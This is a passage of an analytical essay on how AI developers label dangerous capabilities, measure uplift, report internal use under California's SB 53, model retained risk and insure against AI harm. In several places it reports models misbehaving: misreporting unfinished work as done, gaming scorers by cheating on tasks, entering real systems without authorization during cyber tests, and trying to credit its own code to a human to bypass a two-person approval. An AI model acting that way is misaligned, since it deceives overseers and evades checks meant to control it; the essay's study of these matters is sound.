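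Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same two verdicts, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept that model out of CB-2. Anthropic (2026) adds in its Transparency Hub, a website of model summaries, that Opus 5.5 sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice.

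Comparing a new model with an earlier one is sound for CB-1, since a model at least as capable as one inside the category also belongs inside it. It is also sound for CB-2 when the new model is weaker than one outside the category. It is risky when the new model is slightly stronger than one just below the threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the first model scores 97, two successors that each gain 2 points will both look only modestly better than the model before, but the second will be over the threshold. Anthropic reports modest gains from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 on its automated tests, and similar performance from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5. It also had experts examine both newer models, which guards against this mistake better than the comparison does.

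Anthropic treats all six models in this table as CB-1 and none as CB-2:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Main reason for staying below CB-2 | Extra limits on advanced biology in the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Weak new ideas and poor judgment in expert trials | Yes |
| Opus 5 | July | About as capable as Mythos 5, with weaknesses of its own | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Modest gains; main weaknesses remain | Yes |
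| Opus 5.5 | September | Similar to Mythos 5.1; main weaknesses remain | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Less capable than Opus 5.5 | No |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Less capable than other models below CB-2; automated tests only | No |

These six models look equally dangerous from their labels alone. The last column is more informative, but it raises a question that Mowshowitz asked in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, which is why Fable 5 needs the stricter biology filters if Opus 5 doesn't. Anthropic cited a tendency to over-engineer designs as one of Opus 5's weaknesses, but its experts had reported the same tendency in Mythos 5, so it can't explain the difference in filters.

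### Who has to prove what

In February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity "as a precaution". In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On September 1 it named Astra its first Critical model in that domain. These statements require different amounts of evidence:

| OpenAI's wording | What a reader may infer | What remains open |
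|---|---|---|
| Treated as High, as a precaution | OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards for High | Whether the model can do what the definition of High describes |
| Cannot rule out Critical | The evidence so far does not exclude the capability | How likely the capability is |
| Critical | OpenAI accepts that the model meets its definition | When the model gained the ability, and how far past the threshold it is |

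"Cannot rule out" is the hardest of these to interpret. A test might raise an alarm for 95 percent of models with a dangerous capability and 20 percent of models without it. If experts gave a model a 10 percent chance of having the capability before the test, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 35 percent. If they started at 50 percent, an alarm should raise it to about 83 percent. In both cases the company could truthfully say that it can't rule out the capability.

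About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High label and its first Critical one, but that gap doesn't measure how long AI took to climb a level. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High label as a precaution, and the model may not have reached High at all. The Critical label was a finding, but Astra may not have become more capable between August and September, since OpenAI may just have gathered more evidence.

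Applying a precautionary label takes little extra work if the company already has the safeguards that go with it. The label also protects the company from the charge that it missed something. But when every new model gets the label, readers can't use it to tell the models apart. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. More than a year later, Anthropic still says it is hard to be fully confident whether *any* model passes CB-1.

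Anthropic avoided arguments over whether a model had crossed its AI research threshold by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required such a report for models above the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The commitment removes its incentive to argue that a model is just below the threshold. This approach works when the extra duty is a report, but a company is unlikely to volunteer for a duty such as withholding the model.

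### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to give it to some of them and not to others. Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI models or the internet alone, and had them attempt laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet group.

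The separate tasks gave the researchers more data. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance by a quarter or more than doubled it. The uncertainty grows over several tasks. If a project needed three such tasks in a row and the same multiplier applied to each, the interval would run from about 0.4 (0.74³) to about 18 (2.62³).

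The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect on the whole sequence, so it doesn't show that the models were safe. By the usual formula, a trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 percent to about 22 percent with AI. It would probably have missed a doubling of the novices' success rate. The trial's estimates are also compatible with no effect, so it doesn't show that the models were dangerous either.

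The result is even weaker evidence about 2026 models, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and newer ones may be better at finding out why an experiment failed. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. The developer from the first section couldn't recruit and train 153 people for one in the two months before its release.

Developers therefore run smaller, paper-based trials. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It found that the model gave significant uplift, but one unusually weak chemist in the group of three could have accounted for much of the difference.

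### How the scoring rules affect the result

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, expressed as the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differ because METR used different ways of counting attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

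Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the scorer leaves out the attempts where it cheated, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon if cheating counts as failure, and within it under the other two rules.

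How to count cheating depends on the risk being assessed. A company that wants to know whether the model could replace its researchers should count cheating as failure, because a fake result is useless. For a company worried about hacking, finding an unexpected way around a test may be the skill it needs to measure. If a framework set its threshold at 40 hours without a rule on cheating, the developer could decide whether the model had crossed it after seeing the results. METR had also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest of the three values falls in the reliable range.

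Minor scoring rules can also move a model across a threshold. Mythos 5 scored below the 0.80 mark on one virology task, although two earlier models had passed it. Anthropic doesn't believe that Mythos 5 knows less, and attributes the score to its shorter answers, which often skip small steps that earn points. This is probably correct, but it means that the test partly measures answer length.

Some tests have become so easy that they no longer tell models apart. Anthropic's recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated AI-research tests, so the company no longer bases its verdict on those tests. For Mythos 5 it relied mainly on its own staff's experience. It drew examples of errors from 886 ordinary uses of the model. In 41 of these the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

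These examples make the verdict more concrete, but Anthropic gives no similar count for its human researchers, who also make mistakes. It also cites unpublished internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Mowshowitz had already objected in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* to Anthropic's reliance on an employee survey when its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

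Anthropic gave outsiders a firmer measure for Opus 5.5. The model scored 55.8 percent on a set of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company expects a model that could replace its research staff to score about 85 percent. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to that figure when the next model appears, if the company keeps the same test.

Models that recognize tests add to the uncertainty in every category.

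### Baselines that move

SB 53's exclusion for information available from sources other than foundation models can make a correct classification out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose a weapon requires ten pieces of know-how. The public can find six, and a model supplies the other four. Over the next two years, scientists publish two of those four, and users post the model's answers about the other two on a web forum. Because a forum is not a foundation model, the developer could now argue that its model adds nothing and no longer falls inside the category, even though more people than ever could make the weapon.

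The argument has some basis, because withdrawing the model would no longer protect anyone from that weapon. But an official who reads that the model "no longer poses" the risk may conclude that the danger has passed. The exclusion removes more models from the category as knowledge spreads, partly through the models themselves.

A category defined against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, tends to grow until it includes nearly every model on sale. CB-1 has no baseline date, but it has also expanded and now covers Anthropic's small, fast Haiku model as well as its most capable ones.

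Comparing a model with its rivals also creates a moving baseline. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic considers the risk that a government could obtain the model's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic says it doesn't assess this risk as higher than for other models already on the market. All developers could say this at the same time, even as their models became more dangerous.

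A developer should state the date of its baseline. When a model leaves a category, the developer should also say whether the model changed or only the baseline did.

### Cyber misuse or loss of control

During cybersecurity tests, four Anthropic models entered other organizations' real systems without authorization. These cases are difficult to classify. No criminal directed the models, so "misuse" doesn't fit well. "Loss of control" doesn't fit well either, because the testers had asked the models to attack something and Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued goals of their own.

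California's definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading control separately, and either one qualifies if the harm is large enough. The choice of category matters more inside a company, because each category has its own tests and safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so only its categories for autonomous models could cover an autonomous cyberattack. At a developer with both categories, the cyber team might measure how well the model can break into a network while another team studies whether it respects limits, and neither team would be responsible for the combination.

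Anthropic's staff saw a harmless example of the second problem. In 9 of the 886 uses, Mythos 5 worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one case, it tried to attribute its own code to a human colleague, which would have reduced the required approvals from two to one, but a permission check blocked the attempt. The same behavior in a model with strong hacking skills could lead it to break into a real system during a test.

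A developer can record an event that involves both risks under both categories and count it once in the total. If 10 events concern only cyberattacks, 10 only loss of control, and 5 both, the developer should report 15 events in each category and 25 in total. Assigning each event to only one category would hide the fact that five involve both risks.

### When the company rewrites the threshold

A company that dislikes how a model is classified can also change the category's definition. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete reported that its policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4.

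Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 it had changed the levels to describe sets of safeguards, and they no longer had to be defined in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to a threshold, and that these were still missing. On this evidence, Anthropic had kept the promise to define thresholds, though only in general terms, and had dropped the part about tests.

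The two sides also disagreed about how openly Anthropic had made the change. Its main list of revisions didn't mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This process makes a hasty change less likely, but everyone involved belongs to the company or to a body it created.

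*Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's February 2026 policy put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic now says that it may analyze a threshold in less detail if it already has the necessary safeguards. That is reasonable for deciding on safeguards, but it gives outsiders less information about what the model can do.

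Anthropic also revised its description of CB-2, though it calls the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3 of the policy requires the model to be able to *replace* world-leading expertise in a complete project. ConductAtlas found the change in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, only weeks before the company had to judge Mythos 5.

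Such a change is only a clarification if it doesn't move any model across the threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. Such a model might well meet a threshold for assisting expert teams, even though Anthropic decided that it fell short of the one for replacing a specialist. This doesn't prove bad faith. The newer wording is more exact, and Anthropic openly listed the updated thresholds for novel weapons and AI research in its August Risk Report. But an outsider can't tell from the verdict alone how much it depends on the model and how much on the new wording.

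### Possible remedies

Common definitions would let outsiders compare developers. But every company would share any gap in the definition, and developers would still reach different verdicts by interpreting words such as "significantly" differently. Developers may find it easier to agree first on words for the strength of the evidence. The United Nations' climate panel, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent. If developers attached a similar range to "cannot rule out", readers could at least tell a remote possibility from a probable one.

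Using dated versions takes less work and needs no agreement among rivals. With each verdict, the company would list the version of the threshold, the version of the model, the date of the baseline and the scoring rule. After a change in wording, it would judge the next model under both the old and the new definition. The SEC's market-risk rule similarly requires companies to give comparable figures after a material change of method. Anthropic already had the evidence to do this for Mythos 5. It does something similar in one of its biology tests, where it has found better measures but still applies the original ones to its benchmarks. A company could still weaken a threshold, but readers could easily see the change.

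An outside body with no release date or revenue to protect could decide whether a model falls inside the category. Current arrangements fall far short of this. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, tested it on five tasks, and received no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR also states that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic accurately describes the external findings as "consistent with" its own verdict on AI research, but a hurried reader could mistake this for certification.

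Other outsiders have only the published documents. MCNAIR's review of the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 relied on public evidence and noted how much the verdict depends on labor-intensive trials. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concerns the transparency and verifiability of the reporting, not the models' capabilities. An outside body with the power to decide would need the helpful-only model, the company's unpublished measurements and experts in fields where few people qualify. It would also have to decide what "functionally substitute" means, and its mistakes would apply to every developer.

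Outside determinations are most useful in close cases, so a law could require them only in those cases. Mythos 5 under CB-2 and Astra in August 2026 would both have qualified, because their developers said they were unsure. But a developer could avoid review by sounding more certain, so the requirement would work better if it depended on a test score that the developer had to name before running the test.

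## Estimating exposure and the risk that remains after safeguards

Once a developer has decided that a model falls inside a category, it can estimate how much harm the model could do and how much of that harm its safeguards would prevent. Banks make this kind of estimate in money, using a prescribed formula. According to the California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for such disclosures, so AI developers choose their own units and methods.

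### What a developer could count

Just as a bank can report its mortgages in flood zones, a developer could report how far a dangerous capability reaches without forecasting an attack. The figures in this table are invented, for the developer with the hacking model:

| Exposure | Invented figure | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| People who can use the capability | 200,000 accounts, 3,000 with a checked identity | No published count; the EU code lists the number of users among the sources of risk to consider |
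| Agents working without a person approving each step | 50,000 sessions a day | No published count; the EU code lists the level of human oversight |
| Use inside the company | Permission to change code in 400 internal projects | SB 53: a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, but no count |
| Connected systems | 1,200 customers' live networks | No published count; the EU code lists access to tools |
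| Harm to other people | $360 million a year | SB 53: summaries of assessments, with no figure; EU code: an estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or words |
| The developer's own legal liability | $900 million claimed in lawsuits | US accounting rules: an estimate of losses that are reasonably possible, or a statement that the company can't make one |

Only the last row comes with anything like a duty to publish a number, and it concerns the developer's own money.

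The company can look up the figures in the first four rows, but it has to forecast the harm to other people. Readers can compare those figures from year to year even if they disagree about the forecast. If the number of unchecked accounts doubles, exposure has grown, whatever the chance of an attack. The rows can't be added together, because the same customer may appear in several of them.

The number of accounts no longer measures exposure if someone steals the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's storage of a model as well as its use and release, so the company should also consider how many people and machines can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

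An AI developer and a bank each hold information that the other needs to estimate the harm well. The bank knows which of its systems run old software, and the developer knows how many people have the tool that could break into them. The BIS, an international institution owned by central banks, notes reports that some central banks have questioned commercial banks about their exposure to new AI models.

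### Internal use

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, sometimes before all its safeguards are ready. SB 53 requires summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from this internal use to be sent to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

The word "any" may leave a gap, since a company that made no assessment in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to summarize. But the company must follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages this risk, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A company whose framework promises quarterly assessments can't simply skip one. The act doesn't list what a summary must contain, so two sentences might be enough.

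Very few people will read these summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The act requires the office to review incident reports from developers, but not the internal-use summaries. Officials may forward incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The office's yearly public report covers only incidents. A serious warning in a summary could therefore reach only a handful of officials, none of whom would be required to act on it.

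LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act also does not require a company to tell the office when it finds a specific and substantial danger to the public. The act does protect certain employees who report such a danger, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

The three-month schedule is also slow. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, a period that can fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. Their guide, which aims to satisfy California, New York and the EU with one document, recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should argue why that use is safe. They would send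 details about insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence, since a public list of weak points would help a disloyal employee.

A useful summary can be short. For example, a hypothetical developer might write that its model has been in internal use since May 3 and can change code in 400 projects, that a person reviews the changes in 310 of them, and that monitoring covers 92 percent of sessions. An official would then know to ask about the 90 projects without human review, which they wouldn't if the developer had written only "We assessed the risk from internal use as low."

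### A worked example

A quantitative risk model breaks a danger into a few inputs, estimates each one, and multiplies them. All the numbers here are invented. In this scenario, criminals use the hacking model to break into companies' networks.

1. *Attempts.* Criminals make 600 serious attempts a year.
2. *Success without the model.* With existing tools, 2 percent succeed, which is 12 break-ins.
3. *Success with the model.* If the model had no safeguards, 5 percent would succeed, which is 30 break-ins. The model adds 18.
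4. *Loss.* Each break-in costs the victims $20 million on average, so the exposure is 18 × $20 million = $360 million a year.
5. *Safeguards.* If safeguards prevent 95 percent of the extra break-ins, the retained risk is $18 million a year. If they prevent 80 percent, it is $72 million.

Safeguards that stop 80 percent of potential harm let through four times as much as safeguards that stop 95 percent (20 percent rather than 5), even though the two may sound almost equally effective.

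Because the model multiplies its inputs, doubling the number of attempts has the same effect as doubling the loss. The input that drives the result is therefore the one the developer knows least about. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as above, with safeguards at 95 percent:

| Input | Favorable value | Unfavorable value | Retained risk a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
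| Attempts | 300 | 1,200 | $9 million to $36 million | 4 |
| Success with the model | 3% | 10% | $6 million to $48 million | 8 |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $80 million | $4.5 million to $72 million | 16 |
| Share that safeguards stop | 99% | 80% | $3.6 million to $72 million | 20 |

With these ranges the safeguards matter most, which is awkward because the developer designs and tests them itself.

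The retained risk would be $150,000 a year if every input took its favorable value and about $1.5 billion, or 10,000 times as much, if every input took its unfavorable value. The four inputs are unlikely to all be favorable or all be unfavorable, so modelers usually run a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results spread.

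The example also assumes that the model doesn't attract new criminals. The BIS warns that attacks can cost as little as $50 to $100 each, and that falling costs make it easier for less sophisticated attackers to take part. If attempts rose to 900, 45 would succeed instead of 12, and the exposure would be $660 million.

### What the average hides

Suppose one successful break-in in a thousand costs more than $1 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe in the state laws. The chance that at least one of the 18 extra break-ins is that bad is:

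1 − 0.999¹⁸ ≈ 1.8% a year

Without safeguards, the chance over ten years is about one in six. Safeguards that stop 95 percent leave 0.9 extra break-ins a year on average and cut the yearly chance to about 0.09 percent. Safeguards that stop 80 percent cut the yearly chance to about 0.36 percent.

The average shows none of this. The average loss is about $20 million whether every break-in costs exactly $20 million or 999 in 1,000 cost $10 million and the other one costs $10 billion. The exposure is $360 million a year in both cases, but only in the second can a single attack be a catastrophe. A developer that reports the average should also report the chance of a loss above $1 billion.

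Even the 0.09 percent may be far too low, because it assumes that safeguards stop the most dangerous attackers as often as everyone else. Suppose amateurs would carry out 95 percent of the extra break-ins and skilled groups the other 5 percent, and the safeguards stop all of the amateurs but none of the skilled groups. The company could truthfully report that its safeguards prevent 95 percent of the extra break-ins. Yet if only the skilled groups can cause a billion-dollar loss, the yearly chance of one is still 1.8 percent.

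### How much risk is acceptable

SB 53 sets no level of risk that would stop a developer from releasing a model or using it inside the company. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to set *acceptance criteria* for each systemic risk, explain why the criteria are appropriate, and go ahead with a model only if the risk meets them. Signatories must also include a safety margin in case their tests missed capabilities or their safeguards work less well than expected.

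The developer in the example might accept a yearly chance of up to 0.1 percent that its model contributes to a billion-dollar attack. It would just meet that limit if its safeguards stopped 95 percent of the extra break-ins, but would exceed it if they stopped only 80 percent. A threefold safety margin would lower the limit to 0.033 percent, and the safeguards would then have to stop about 98 percent of the extra break-ins.

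The code lets each company choose the level of risk it will accept, so a rival could accept a 1 percent risk and pass with safeguards that are only 50 percent effective. It also lets companies express their estimates in words such as "moderate". A criterion in words is much easier to meet, because the people who want to release the model decide whether the risk is moderate. The code would be stronger if signatories had to publish their accepted level of risk as a number before testing the model.

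### Published models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of this type, built at SaferAI, a research organization. The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the model estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. It estimates the chance of success separately for each stage of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines.

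The hard part is estimating an attacker's chance of success from an AI model's test score. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the links between capability and risk as too complex to calculate directly, so the researchers asked experts. A typical question was how likely a given type of attacker would be to complete a given stage of an attack with a model that could solve test exercises up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

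One scenario concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The targets are small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked the baseline against what is known about the criminals. It implies that each gang member takes in about $210,000 a year before costs. Extended to all such gangs, it implies about $600 million in ransoms, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. This reasonably supports the baseline, but not any estimate of what AI adds.

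With AI, the estimated yearly damage in this scenario is:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve all the test exercises | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The range in the first row spans a factor of about 200. The most likely value is almost the same as the baseline, but this doesn't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference, because the most likely value doesn't reflect the long upper tail. The baseline also comes from multiplying single numbers, so the two values aren't strictly comparable.

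The estimates of AI's effect in this table came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues told to answer as five different security experts. The researchers also gave the same scenario to nine real experts, who expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

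Late-2025 AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-level state hackers. One explanation from the simulated experts is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes. At least part of the reduction is therefore probably an artifact of the method.

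All nine models assume that attackers can use the AI freely, without safeguards, so the dollar figures are estimates of exposure. To estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, a developer would have to multiply AI's contribution by the chance that an attacker gets past them. The models also assume that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

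A full round with human experts for one scenario costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later online account of the work. A developer with $4 billion in revenue could easily afford that, but if it released models every two months, each estimate would be finished about when the next model arrived. SaferAI is now extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

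### Ratings in words

Developers mostly describe retained risk in words. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that cover what its models can do, what protects against misuse or sabotage, and how much risk it thinks remains. It uses ratings such as "very low" and "low". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead uses a yes-or-no test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so readers can't tell from a yes how much risk is left.

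The worked example shows how hard these statements are to compare. With safeguards at 95 percent, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack was 0.09 percent, or about 1 in 1,100. Anthropic could call that "low" or "very low", since neither term has a numerical range. OpenAI could leave it out, because its framework counts economic harm as severe only from hundreds of billions of dollars. California would count it if the risk is "foreseeable and material". A reader who saw "very low" in one company's report and "sufficiently minimized" in another's could not tell which model was safer.

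Comparing one company's ratings over time works only slightly better. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low. In April 2026 it gave the same rating to Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models. The addition is useful because it shows the direction of change. But if the 0.09 percent in the example doubled with each of the next five models, it would reach 2.9 percent, and the company could write "very low, but higher than before" through much of that increase.

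The ratings also tend to leave out the period they cover. A 0.1 percent chance per year is a different risk from a 0.1 percent chance over a model's time on the market. A company with six models on sale also has to say whether a rating covers one model or all six together.

People disagree about what words for likelihood mean even when they chose the words together. In 1951 a group of American intelligence analysts agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

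The UN climate panel's numerical ranges avoid this, but its scale wouldn't suit catastrophes. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 percent, so a yearly risk of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in a million would get the same label. Developers would need a scale that goes down in tenfold steps, with separate words for 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. They could keep "very low" if they said which step it meant.

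### The case against numbers

A figure such as $18 million looks like a measurement even if all its inputs are guesses. Readers will quote it without the range, and managers may come to trust it. Value at risk had this effect at banks, even though they had far better data.

The data on AI-assisted harm are poor even for ransomware, one of the best-documented computer crimes. Murray and colleagues found that the security firm CrowdStrike put the average ransom payment at $2.73 million, while Coveware, which handles ransom negotiations, put it at about $550,000. Estimates of the share of victims who pay ranged from 30 percent to well over half. For a pandemic started with an AI model's help, there are no past losses on which to base an estimate.

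A reader named Fabien made a more fundamental objection in the comments on SaferAI's post. He thinks experts would give better answers if someone just described the new AI model to them and asked how much damage it would do in a year. He argues that multiplying many small estimates leaves out whatever the risk model's author forgot. For example, the number of attacks may rise sharply if they become very profitable, and if losses become very large, defenders will spend more and governments may step in. Experts can also agree on every small question and still disagree about the total, and multiplying their estimates hides that disagreement.

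SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert may be imagining a different attack. A detailed model also shows which stage of an attack contributes most to the risk, and so where a safeguard would help most. But SaferAI conceded that multiplying the estimates might cancel any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. It hasn't compared the two approaches or checked its models against real incidents. It hopes eventually to use broad estimates to correct the detailed ones.

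SaferAI's main argument for quantifying risk comes from nuclear power. In 1975 American regulators published *WASH-1400*, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and the regulators partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that small, ordinary-looking failures contributed more to the risk than the spectacular ones regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such small failures. Regulators later set a limit on the probability of core damage, below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

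The comparison makes estimates of AI risk look somewhat more reliable than they are. Valves and pumps fail often enough for engineers to measure the failure rate, and they don't respond to a better alarm by changing their behavior, as attackers do. The nuclear study is better evidence that writing down the assumptions is useful than that the final figure will be accurate.

That is enough reason to publish a model, provided the company includes the inputs and ranges. An outsider who thinks safeguards stop 80 percent of attackers, not 95, can put the new value into the worked example and get $72 million, but can't recalculate a rating of "very low". Such a rating also involves guesswork, since whoever wrote it must have had some idea of the probability and the harm.

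A company's lawyers may still prefer to describe the risk in words, because a number can turn out to be wrong. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest range with its assumptions stated should qualify. The exemption doesn't cover securities lawsuits, so a developer that sells shares faces more legal risk.

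### Insurance

An insurer has to price a risk and loses money if the price is too low, so a working insurance market would give outsiders an estimate of AI risk from someone other than the developer. The current market mostly shows that insurers are reluctant to make such an estimate.

Many companies have general liability policies that don't mention AI and may cover some harm from it by default. Insurers are moving to exclude such harm, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in these policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This figure counts filings, so it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

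Insurers also sell policies specifically for AI, but some cover only a model the customer has declared, used for its declared purpose. A company that replaces its model every few months could easily end up with a policy that covers only the old one. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, this could exclude nearly every large AI model, since Anthropic says developers can't fully control any given output.

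The developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. OpenAI was considering *self-insurance*, which means setting aside its own money, in this case from its investors, to cover losses. Anthropic was using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement, five times the amount of OpenAI's insurance. Self-insurance may help a company pay on time, but its shareholders still bear the loss.

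Anthropic warns of the same problem in its S-1. CBS News quotes the company's statement that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" in the filing. The company adds that it may be unable to get cover for some liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

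Insurers' capacity is a problem because AI could cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million break-in. If the break-ins are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and reserves of $130 million would nearly always be enough. But if an AI model finds a flaw in software that half the customers use, and criminals exploit it against all of them in the same week, the insurer owes $5 billion. Insurance Business' *How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* reports that analysts worry about this kind of event and that some insurers are capping losses. These caps protect insurers by making customers bear more of the loss.

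National Law Review compares insuring AI with insuring computer crime. Ordinary policies covered computer crime by default until insurers wrote exclusions, and a separate market for cyber insurance then grew to fill the gap. AI insurance may develop the same way for moderate losses. Catastrophes would be harder to insure, because spreading losses among customers doesn't help much when they all have losses at once.

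### Who pays for the rest

In another invented case, an attack does $10 billion of damage, and a court holds the developer responsible for 30 percent of it. The developer has $300 million of cover:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The developer's insurers | $0.3 billion |
| The developer, and so its shareholders | $2.7 billion |
| The victims, their own insurers, and any government that helps them | $7 billion |

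In principle the criminals owe the $7 billion, but victims rarely find them, let alone collect from them. If the developer could pay only $1 billion, another $1.7 billion would move to the bottom row. If the court found the developer wasn't liable at all, the whole $10 billion would be in the bottom row.

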